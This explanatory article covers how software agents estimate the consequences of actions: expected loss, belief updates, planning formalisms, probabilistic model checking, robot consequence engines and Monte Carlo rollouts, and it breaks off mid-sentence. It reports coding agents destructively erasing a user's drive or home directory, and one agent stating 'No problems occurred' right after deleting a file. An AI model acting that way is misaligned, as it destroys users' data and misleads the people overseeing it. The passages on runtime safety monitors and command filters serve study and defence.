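# How software agents estimate the consequences of their actions at runtime

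## What an agent must know to estimate the consequences of an action

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, without a person approving each one. Examples include the programs that control delivery drones and warehouse robots, and language-model agents, in which a large language model picks the actions and calls tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Before it acts, an agent can estimate which results are possible, how likely each one is, and how bad each would be. An estimate is made at runtime if the program makes it while operating, rather than its designers making it beforehand. Decision theory supplies the rule for weighing uncertain results, and planning and robotics supply many of the methods for predicting them.

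A missing or mistaken estimate can turn a routine request into a serious loss of data. In 2025, a developer asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can rebuild. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent issued a system-level command that permanently erased the entire D: drive on the developer's machine.

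Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had confirmed real harm or demonstrated a working attack, and deletion accounted for 39% of the operations involved. Among the reports that made clear whether the data was recovered, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. People post about disasters more readily than near misses, so these figures describe reported harm and can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs per session.

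### States, beliefs and outcomes

The state is the set of facts about the world at a given moment that affect what an action does. For a command that deletes a folder, the state includes which files the folder holds, whether any running program reads them, and whether a backup exists elsewhere. The outcome is the state that follows the action. Deleting the folder may cause no problems, or it may make tonight's payroll run fail.

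An agent seldom sees the whole state. It gets observations, such as a sensor reading, a file's date or the text a command prints. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes observations as a noisy and lossy function of the state, meaning that some facts are distorted and others are missing. The agent uses observations to form beliefs. A belief here is the probability the agent assigns to a proposition, such as 0.97 to "this folder is unused", and the term doesn't imply an inner life. The agent also needs a world model to predict the outcome of an action in a given state. This model may be a set of rules, a simulator or a trained network.

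Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone with a benign goal. Its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. Changing the goal would not help, because the error is in the map.

According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent's decision depends on its abilities (the options open to it), its beliefs and observations, and its preferences. In an earlier edition, the chapter *Planning Under Uncertainty* warns against adding the truth to this list, because an agent that does not know what is true can act only on what it believes.

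### Expected loss

The estimate represents preferences as losses, which are numbers for how bad each outcome is, with gains counting as negative losses. A goal such as "free some disk space" is not enough, because it only sorts outcomes into success and failure and treats all failures alike. Maximising the probability of reaching a goal is also not always sensible. In the textbook's example, an agent that aims to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident would refuse to get into a car, walk along a pavement or even go down to the ground floor.

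The expected loss of an action is the average of the losses of all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EL(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · L(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and L(o) is the loss attached to that outcome. The agent works out this figure for every option it has, doing nothing included, and takes the option with the lowest. When it cannot see the state, the probability of an outcome has two ingredients:

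P(o | a) = Σₛ b(s) · T(o | s, a)

An agent can estimate the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o* by summing b(s) T(o | s, a) over all possible states *s*. Here b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to the world being in state *s*, and T(o | s, a) is the world model's probability that taking *a* in that state leads to *o*. An agent with a perfect model of what deletion does can therefore still badly misjudge the outcome if it is mistaken about which folder it is looking at.

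Why take an average, and not plan for the likeliest outcome or the worst? Levine gives the classical answer, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- They do not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly.
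- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a numerical score called utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. The conditions leave the score's zero point and unit arbitrary, so multiplying every loss by ten changes no decision.

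Levine also points out that the theorem's ideal agent is impractical, because no real program can perform exact probability updates and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. A working agent instead sums over a short list of outcomes and assigns zero probability to all others, including failures nobody thought of.

An agent must consider at least two possibilities, that the action is right and that it is wrong. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a design for a layer between an agent and its tools, defines the expected harmful loss of a proposed tool call as *p* · *c*. Here *p* is the probability that the call is invalid, given the task, the rules and the state of the system, and *c* is the consequence if it is invalid, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper compares a read-only search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of being an error. If the harm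 is 0.05 for the search and 0.9 for the transfer, the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.18. The transfer's expected loss is 18 times as large, even though the error rates are the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation that gave several rules the same choice of safeguards and the same computing budget. When the rule prioritized the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of task runs still contained a seriously harmful error. Ranking actions by *p* · *c* reduced that to 5.82%. Ranking by consequence alone reduced it further, to 4.38%, but led to more total harm than ranking by *p* · *c*. The simulator's design partly determines these results, since it scores harm by consequence and assumes how well each safeguard works. The comparison still fairly illustrates how many serious errors an agent can fail to prevent if it tracks only its own uncertainty.

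### One belief, two actions

Suppose an agent must free disk space on a company's server. It has found a large folder and believes, with probability 0.97, that the folder is unused. It can delete the folder, leave it alone, or move it to a recoverable bin on a separate disk, which would also free the space. The numbers in this example are invented, and their unit is arbitrary.

Freeing the space is worth 2. If the folder is in use, deleting it counts as a loss of 200 because somebody's work is gone for good, while moving it to the bin counts as a loss of 4 because a job breaks and the folder has to be restored. Doing nothing scores 0 either way. Gains are counted as positive here, so the last column shows expected value, which is expected loss with the sign reversed, and the agent should choose the action with the highest figure.

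| Action | Folder unused (0.97) | Folder in use (0.03) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +2 | −200 | −4.06 |
| Move to bin | +2 | −4 | +1.82 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum for deleting the folder is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 200 = 1.94 − 6 = −4.06. The sum for moving it to the bin is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 4 = 1.94 − 0.12 = +1.82. Moving the folder to the bin is therefore the best of the three options, and deleting it is worse than leaving it alone.

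The belief is the same in both rows, but whether 97% is "sure enough" depends on the action. A stronger belief could make deletion better than doing nothing, and how strong it must be depends on the gains and losses. An agent that planned only for the most likely outcome would see no difference between deleting and binning, since each most probably yields +2; they differ only in the unlikely column. As the textbook points out, an agent reasoning under uncertainty has to consider what may happen as well as what is most likely to happen.

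If the 0.97 is accurate, about 97 of a hundred such folders are unused and three are not. Deleting all hundred gains 194 and loses 600, while moving them all to the bin gains 194 and loses 12. If fewer than 97% are unused, both results get worse, and the result for deletion gets worse much faster.

The value of zero for doing nothing is also an assumption, because inaction can have consequences. Suppose the disk is about to fill up and bring down a database, which makes the value of doing nothing −50. Then even deletion, at −4.06, is better than doing nothing, though the bin is still the best choice.

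### Why designers cannot do all the sums in advance

In principle, an engineer could work out the best action for every situation and store the answers in the program. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) calls a system *automatic* if it carries out decisions its designers made beforehand, and *autonomous* if it simulates its options on a world model and then chooses based on the content of its beliefs.

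In Rakow's toy example, the agent is a car that must decide whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it clears the junction first and the turn is safe; if it is slow, turning causes a collision. The agent cannot observe whether the other car is fast or slow, but it believes that red cars are fast and blue ones slow. Its colour sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so it starts with a false belief about the other car. One step later, the sensor reads the colour correctly, the agent revises its belief, and it makes the right choice at the junction.

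If the sensor is permanently reversed, an engineer who knows about the fault can write a rule that makes the car turn exactly when it estimates that the other car is slow. The rule works every time, even though the car predicts that each of those turns will end in a crash. Rules written in advance can therefore outperform runtime estimates whenever the designer has information the agent lacks.

A list can cover the handful of states at Rakow's junction, but a computer's file system has no practical limit on its states. Makers of coding agents have still tried lists. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in 4,700 lines of code in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and 122 rules in 5,600 lines in VS Code Copilot. These rules match the text of a command, but the text does not determine the effect. Many different commands delete files, so blocking one leaves the others available. A single command can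 also do different things in different circumstances. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the command line interprets an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory. Filters that did not account for effects played a part in 52 of the 290 reports.

Nobody writing the rules could know whether the folder on the server would be in use this afternoon. Some of the estimate can still be made at the design stage. *CASEL* sensibly has the designers set a base severity for each tool, based on factors such as write access and privilege, and has the program scale it at runtime by the size of the particular action, such as the number of records it touches or the amount of money it moves.

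### One pass through the loop

In an ordinary language-model agent, the model proposes a tool call, and a surrounding program called the harness executes it, sometimes after asking the user. The harness then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next call. Runtime estimation adds two steps between the proposal and the execution, predicting the call's consequences and weighing them.

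On the server, the agent first proposes deleting the folder. It predicts a harmless deletion with probability 0.97 and a destructive one with probability 0.03. It weights the value of each outcome by its probability, gets a total of −4.06, and does not delete the folder. It then proposes moving the folder to the bin, gets +1.82, and does so. Afterwards it observes that the disk has more free space and that no program has reported an error so far. If a scheduled job fails the next morning because a file is missing, the agent becomes much less confident that the folder was unused and restores it.

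Levine describes the belief update as a two-step recursion. The agent first applies its world model to its old belief to get a predicted belief about the new state, then corrects that prediction using what it observes. The corrected belief is the starting point for the next action.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a working version of the holding-back step, a method called BlackSwan for agents that act by writing code. If the code would call any function that changes the system, BlackSwan holds it back and tests it first. Code that only reads information runs immediately. The test follows the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science: BlackSwan identifies observable facts that would show the action to be wrong, then checks for them, rather than judging whether the action looks correct. For the folder, those facts might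 be that a program has one of the folder's files open or that a scheduled job mentions the folder's path. Such checks take time and are worth running only when they might change the decision.

The observing step can miss damage, because a command's output does not always show it. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

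An undetected error also becomes part of the state in which the agent takes every later action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from a wrong action therefore includes everything that follows from it, and that agents tend to proceed without recording the assumptions they made to fill gaps. This can happen over increasingly long tasks. Levine reports that, on a suite of software tasks, the length of task that AI systems complete about half the time rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The more steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work, the more often it acts on a belief that no person has checked. The expected losses from each step add up whether or not the errors are related.

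## Ways to represent what an action could do

An agent can store its world model in several forms, and the form limits what it can predict. This section compares four forms using a single command. An agent that maintains a company's customer database proposes to drop the fax number column, deleting the column and its data. This would free some space but might break a billing program that still reads the column. The probabilities in this example are invented.

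### Preconditions and effects

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators leading from a description of the current world to one in which it can prove a goal. Classical planners still use the format named after that program. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false:

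```
drop_column(fax, customers)
  preconditions: column_exists(fax, customers), may_alter(agent, customers)
  add:           space_freed(customers)
  delete:        column_exists(fax, customers), stored(fax_numbers)
```

*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) gives the rule for the next state:

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The planner takes the facts that hold now, removes those the action deletes and inserts those it adds. Every other fact stays the same.

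Without that convention, someone would have to state that dropping a column doesn't change the prices, doesn't change the other tables, and so on for every action and every fact it leaves unchanged. This is called the frame problem. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque adopt the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's solution, which assumes that the listed effects are complete and infers that everything else stays the same. They also assume that no standing constraints link one fact to another, because such constraints can introduce indirect effects. "Billing works only while every column it reads exists" is one such constraint. The description above omits it, so a planner would predict that billing still works after the drop.

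Whoever writes the description can include billing if they think of it, but the format cannot express how likely the breakage is. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) partly addresses this for robots by letting a fact be known true, known false or neither, and by allowing an information-gathering action only when the fact is neither. With this approach, the database agent could plan to search the company's code before dropping anything, but it still could not distinguish a 60% chance that the column is unused from a 99% chance.

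Tools for language-model agents usually come with instructions for calling them but little about what they change. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) used language models to infer preconditions, effects and a risk label for 100 synthetic tools. The models did best when given both a tool's documentation and records of the state before and after successful calls. A filter then used the inferred descriptions to show an agent only the tools it needed next. The agent completed 98% of 102 tasks, compared with 99% using hand-written descriptions. The tools and their results were simulated, and real documentation is likely to be messier.

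### A table of outcome probabilities

A Markov decision process replaces the single predicted state with a probability distribution. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, define it as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and available action. Designers can attach a reward or a loss to each action as well. For the drop, the function might look like this:

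| State before the drop | Column gone, programs work | Column gone, a program fails | Column still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program reads the column | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A program reads the column | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column covers commands that time out or that the database refuses, as some databases do when a stored query depends on the affected column.

One can build such a table from STRIPS descriptions. Bacchus and colleagues treat an unreliable action as one of several reliable actions, and the agent does not control which one occurs. For example, their robot may try to advance 0.7 metres but advance 0.8. Similarly, "drop" can stand for a completed drop or a refused one, each with its own effects.

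According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that plans a sequence of actions but cannot predict their effects precisely needs a policy instead of a fixed series of steps. A policy assigns an action to every state. For example, the agent might drop a database column if no program reads it and ask the owner otherwise.

The next state can depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include any history that matters. This makes the table grow quickly, since twenty yes-or-no facts produce 1,048,576 states. The more serious problem for the database agent is that it does not know which row of the table applies.

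### Beliefs about a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process adds observations, along with the probability O(z | s) of making observation *z* in state *s*. The agent uses them to correct its belief b(s) by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) = O(z | s) · b(s) / Σₛ′ O(z | s′) · b(s′)

Reading a log does not alter who uses the column, so here the agent can skip the prediction step that would otherwise come first.

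Suppose that programs read one in ten of the company's columns, so the agent starts with a belief of 0.10 that this one is in use. It searches the last 30 days of database queries and finds none that touch the column. If no program uses the column, the search is certain to find nothing. If some program does, the search still finds nothing with probability 0.20, because some jobs run only once a quarter. The new belief that the column is in use is

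(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022

The chance that the drop breaks a program falls from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to about 0.02.

Searching the same log again would give the agent no new information, because a quarterly job would be missing from it both times. A program that treated the second search as new evidence would wrongly lower the belief to 0.004. The robot in the paper by Bacchus and colleagues does benefit from measuring its distance to a wall several times with a noisy sensor, as long as the errors vary from one reading to the next. For the log, a designer can prevent the mistake by splitting "in use" into "in use daily" and "in use quarterly".

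Planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation. Even with only two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and a full policy needs an action for each. Archibald and colleagues avoided partially observable processes partly for this reason. They also doubt that every kind of uncertainty, such as ambiguity, has an exact probability.

### Causing something and observing it

An agent might take the numbers in the table from the company's records, but these can be misleading. Suppose there have been 1,000 columns, of which programs read 100. Engineers, who usually knew which were in use, dropped 450 of the 900 unused columns and 5 of the 100 in use. A program failed after each of those 5 drops and after none of the others, so failures followed 5 of 455 drops, or 1.1%. But if the agent drops a column at random, the chance of a failure is 10%.

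A structural causal model, a form developed largely by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, keeps these two figures apart. It has an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and chance:

- R = 1 if a program reads the column, which happens for 10% of columns
- D = 1 if someone drops the column, which in the records depends on R
- F = 1 if a program fails, which happens when R = 1 and D = 1

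To predict its own action, the agent deletes the equation for D and sets D to 1, written do(D = 1). The other equations stay. Engineers' caution no longer affects whether the drop happens, and the two probabilities come apart:

P(F = 1 | D = 1) = 5/455 ≈ 0.011

P(F = 1 | do(D = 1)) = P(R = 1) = 0.10

A Markov decision process also gives the right answer if its state includes R, because each row of its transition table then holds R fixed. Estimating the table from records that leave out R introduces the error.

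The agent can also use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. If billing fails after the drop, the agent can keep what it has learned about R, set D to 0 and check whether F is still 1. Here F is no longer 1, so the agent has reason to blame the drop and restore the column. Somebody has to supply the causal structure, though, because the same records often fit several structures. An agent may find out that it has the wrong one only when an action has an unexpected result.

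### Agents that choose among stored plans

A STRIPS planner assembles plans from action descriptions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent instead chooses from a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are goals or events it should respond to, and its intentions are the plans it has started. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of a plan in the BDI language AgentSpeak: a goal, some guard conditions and a sequence of actions. One for the database might be:

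```
+!free_space : unused(fax) & copied(fax) <- drop_column(fax); notify_owner.
```

The agent considers this plan only while it has the goal of freeing space, and adopts it only if both guards hold. Researchers are still extending these languages. For example, *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) adds a new plan structure to the Jason and ASTRA platforms.

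Traditionally, an AgentSpeak agent either believes a statement such as `unused(fax)` or does not. Adding a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, can let the agent assign the statement a probability instead. *Probabilistic Selection in AgentSpeak(L)* (2014) lists AgentSpeak(PL), a language with such a network built in, among earlier work.

In Archibald and colleagues' language CAN+, each belief has two integers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. New evidence adds to one of them, and the agent holds the belief if the evidence in favour exceeds the evidence against. Their example is a robotic submarine that must find a pipeline, survey it and send a report, choosing a depth setting for each stage. It starts with (0, 3) for "pipe found". A scan at the "high" setting adds 5 in favour with probability 0.9 or 1 against with probability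 0.1.

This is simple to program, but a guard checks only which integer is larger. Evidence of (4, 3) that a column is unused would let the agent drop it just as (40, 3) would, and neither pair gives a probability for calculating expected loss. The chosen weights can also have odd effects. In the submarine example, a successful scan at the "low" setting adds only 3 in favour, which produces a tie at (3, 3), so the submarine does not believe it has found the pipe even though it has.

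CAN+ also treats beliefs as independent, which can badly understate a risk. Suppose the agent believes there is a 0.10 chance that the column is in use and a 0.05 chance that its backup is unreadable. The chance of both is 0.005 if these are independent, but it could be as high as 0.05 if neglected databases tend to have both problems. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives a way to compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and these bounds hold however the uncertain facts are correlated.

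### Computing a plan's chance of success at runtime

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a model such as a Markov decision process and computes how likely some event is, for example that a plan finishes. PRISM is a widely used one. It covers all possible runs of the model by solving equations. Once a policy has fixed every choice, what remains is a Markov chain, and the chance x(s) of reaching the goal from state *s* satisfies

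x(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) · x(s′)

with x = 1 at the goal and x = 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. If choices remain, the checker can look for the policy that makes the chance highest or lowest.

An agent tries to drop an unused database column and retries whenever the drop fails. If each attempt has a 0.98 chance of success, the probability x that the agent eventually succeeds satisfies x = 0.98 + 0.02x, so x = 1 with unlimited retries. The calculation is more useful with a limit on the number of steps. With two attempts, the probability of success is 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996.

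Archibald and colleagues found that the submarine's best possible chance of mission success was 0.81. The chance of ending with the pipe found, the thruster working and the report sent was 0.73. In the model, the mission succeeds once the submarine has tried to send its report, even if the report never arrives. Building the model took 170 seconds on a laptop, and answering a question about it took 0.73 seconds. In a second example, about a drone surveying patches of land, building time grew exponentially with the number of patches, from seconds to hours. They built and analysed both models before the agent ran.

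Izzo, Qu and Veres proposed putting PRISM inside the agent in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016). In one of their examples, a boat has to explore two areas on limited fuel, and bad weather doubles its fuel consumption. When several plans apply, PRISM computes the chance of completing the mission from the state each plan leads to, and the agent picks the plan with the highest chance.

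LISA is a BDI agent design that runs all triggered plans in parallel, which removes most of the arbitrary choices from the agent's reasoning and keeps the model small. The programmer states how likely each action is to report success and how long the report usually takes, and a translator turns the agent program into a PRISM model. A second paper, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), reports times for a mine-hunting boat with ten plans, tested only as a model and not at sea. On a laptop, PRISM took 38 seconds to build a model of 270,268 states and 1.9 seconds to compute the lowest chance of finishing within 100 steps of the model, which was 0.64. A slow boat can take two seconds per decision if the model is ready before it sets out.

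Choosing the plan most likely to succeed treats all failures alike. PRISM can also calculate expected total rewards or costs, but Archibald and colleagues found this hard to use with unreliable actions, because PRISM gives the expected total as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the target state.

*AgentAssay* (2026) argues that nobody can construct an explicit state space for language-model agents, because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces the state to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. *ProbGuard* counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of facts to another, and the model checker PRISM uses those counts to compute the chance of staying safe from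 each combination. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Each PRISM computation took 430 milliseconds. If a model has only a few states, the monitor can compute all the answers beforehand and look them up. Lookups took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and under 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states. In a driving simulator, a check took about 100 milliseconds.

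The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. Without the monitor, 40.6% of its runs were unsafe and it completed 59.4% of its tasks. Warnings at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, and warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, but their error guarantee would need at least 185 for driving and 530 for the household tasks, so the outputs are better evidence of which situations are riskier than of the exact risk.

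ProbGuard's model is also a Markov chain, with no separate entry for each action. It estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if the agent carries on as usual, so it can't compare possible actions, such as dropping a column and renaming it. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another system, AgentGuard, learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks that model instead. ProbGuard was the only study of probabilistic safety in the survey, so the evidence for language-model agents is still limited.

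### Outcomes that have no variable

Suppose that dropping the fax column locks the customer table for four minutes, during which the company's online shop can't take orders. None of the four descriptions of the drop has a variable for the lock. The probabilities in each row of the probability table already add up to 1, so a stalled shop has a probability of zero. More evidence won't change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and the result will still be zero.

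Methods that learn their models have the same limit if people choose the variables. For example, a household model whose variables describe only the stove cannot represent a tap left running. Babu and Iyer's system accepts only effects from a predefined vocabulary, so it could not represent the lock even if a recorded call had caused one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error guarantee does not cover a poor choice of facts.

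A designer can cover unlisted outcomes by adding one called "something else" with a probability of, say, 0.01. The agent also needs a loss for that outcome, and the model gives no basis for choosing 1 over 10,000. Similarly, no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete, which is known as the qualification problem. A network trained to predict a command's results as text has no fixed list of variables, so its prediction may include an unlisted effect, such as a lock, if its training data included similar cases.

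## Simulating an action before taking it

A simulator works out an action's effects by running a copy of the situation forward, so it can reveal effects nobody listed, whereas a STRIPS description or a probability table contains only the effects someone put into it. For example, the database agent could restore last night's backup on a spare machine, drop the fax column there and run the company's programs against the copy. If billing still reads the column, it will fail there. If the agent also replays a morning's orders, the four-minute lock will appear as a queue of stalled orders, even though nobody defined a variable for it.

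This is forward simulation, and it has four steps:

1. The agent copies the current state, or its best estimate of it, into the simulator.
2. For each candidate action, it starts from that copy, applies the action and runs the simulator forward for a set time, the look-ahead.
3. It scores what happened.
4. It uses the scores to veto actions or to choose one.

Each candidate action has to be simulated from the same starting copy, or the second trial would include changes made by the first. The simulator can either choose the action itself or only veto actions that another part of the program ranks. If it chooses, its errors determine what the agent does. With only a veto, the agent can keep working when the simulator is switched off.

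### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine" that vets a real robot's actions by simulating the robot, nearby robots and the arena they share. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and changes the scores the controller uses to pick its next action. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the engine is meant to rule out bad actions rather than tell the robot what to do.

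The engine starts a new round of simulations every half second. Its simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate about 300 seconds in each round. Winfield and colleagues set the look-ahead to 10 seconds, which allows about 30 candidate actions. In 10 seconds the other robots travel about 70 cm, and the robot with the engine can travel up to a metre. Each candidate action is to drive to one point on a 6 by 5 grid, which covers a square metre around the robot's goal and a hazard.

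The paper explains the scoring with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
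| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, which here is "ahead right", since a bump is better than a fall. Under this rule, any reduction in danger to the human, however small, outweighs any danger to the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robots in the experiments instead used a weighted sum, with weights that could give the human's safety the same priority.

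In the experiments, the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The robot with the engine, called A, first had to reach a goal on the far side by itself, and it avoided the hole every time. Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot, H, as a stand-in for a human. H couldn't sense the hole and drove straight at it. Once A's simulation showed H falling in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance made H turn aside, and A went back to its course. Robot A rescued H in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

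The test conditions made the engine's task easier. Overhead cameras gave A the position of everything, the programmers had given it information about the hole, and the simulator ran on a laptop connected by WiFi because the robot's own computer was too small.

### Two robots in danger

In a third set of trials, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

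In the runs where A saved neither robot, it had time to save one. The videos showed it setting off toward one robot, turning toward the other almost immediately, and arriving too late for both. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) wrote that the robot "changes its mind". When a reader objected, Winfield agreed that the robot has no mind and that it changes its decision.

The simulator correctly predicted that both robots would fall in. The failure came from how A used the predictions. Each simulation of "drive toward H" assumed that A would keep driving toward H for 10 seconds, but A chose again every half second and could abandon its last choice. The successful runs were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A was already driving toward it before the engine detected danger to the other.

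One remedy is a small penalty for switching, so that A abandons a rescue only for a clearly better one. Another reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots break a tie at random and then stick to the result. Sticking to it is essential, because a robot that chose at random again every half second would waver just as badly. Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should write it.

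Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scene on a 5-by-5 grid and checked the engine's logic with a model checker. They proved that whenever a person was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that person did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. These results apply to the grid version, which has finitely many states and none of the real arena's noise.

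### The corridor experiment

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the engine in a more crowded setting. A robot had to travel the length of a 2.2 m by 1 m corridor while five others drove around, bouncing off the walls and each other. It was supposed to stay at least 22 cm from every other robot. The main measure was the danger ratio, the share of the run during which another robot was closer than that.

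Real robots ran 54 trials, each paired with a baseline trial from the same starting positions. The baseline robot drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

| Real robots, mean of 54 runs | Baseline | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

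The benefit is large, but the baseline was weak. Its sensors had a range of less than 22 cm, so it couldn't keep to the limit. A simple rule that used the overhead cameras to steer away from nearby robots might have achieved part of the benefit without simulation. The engine also ran an exact copy of the other robots' control code, and no such copy could be made for people in a hospital corridor.

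Blum and colleagues repeated the comparison entirely in software, with 88 runs, and the danger ratio fell from 22.3% to 0.35%. In those runs the engine's simulator and the "world" were the same program, so the difference between 0.35% and the 2.0% measured on real robots shows roughly how much the mismatch between simulator and reality raises the ratio. The estimate is rough because they discarded software runs in which a simulated robot got stuck on a wall.

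If the engine simulates too far ahead, nearly every action eventually ends in danger, and the robot stops moving. Blum and colleagues let the look-ahead vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, the engine lengthened it by 50% for the next round. After a dangerous result, the engine shortened it by 20% and immediately ran the simulation again.

### Many runs for uncertain outcomes

The consequence engine gets one prediction per action from each simulation, so it can't distinguish a 1% chance of a collision from a 40% chance. Monte Carlo estimation deals with this by simulating the same action many times with different random draws. Each run is called a rollout. The agent first draws a state from its belief, then lets the simulator draw what happens, and finally averages the losses:

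EL(a) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ L(oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the outcome of run *i* and *n* is the number of runs. The method needs no list of outcomes and no formula for their probabilities, only a simulator that produces them about as often as the world does.

An estimate averaged over n simulated runs has random error. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the right answer, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results across runs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

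In the folder example from the first section, deletion gains 2 with probability 0.97 and loses 200 with probability 0.03, so its true expected value is −4.06, with a standard deviation of about 34. With 20 rollouts, there is a 54% chance that none of them draws a folder in use, in which case the agent estimates the value of deleting at +2. With 100 rollouts, that chance is still about 5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes roughly 119,000 rollouts. The agent could calculate the expected value directly in this example, but it can't when the outcome depends on thousands of interacting events.

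### Searching through sequences

Most tasks need several actions in a row, and the number of sequences grows very quickly. With 30 candidates at each of five decisions, there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million. Blum and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the robot sticks to one action for the whole look-ahead. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the sequences but spends its rollouts on the promising ones. It builds a tree whose branches are actions and their results, and repeats four steps:

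1. Starting from the current state, follow the tree down, picking an action at each point, until reaching its edge.
2. Add a new branch there.
3. From the new branch, play random or quickly chosen actions to the end of the task, or to a fixed depth.
4. Add the result to the running average of every action on the path.

When an action has uncertain results, the simulator draws one on each pass, and the tree has a separate branch for each result drawn so far. Some programs replace the random play in step 3 with a trained network that estimates how good a position is.

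The picking in step 1 has to balance actions that look good against those the program has barely tried. A common method, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

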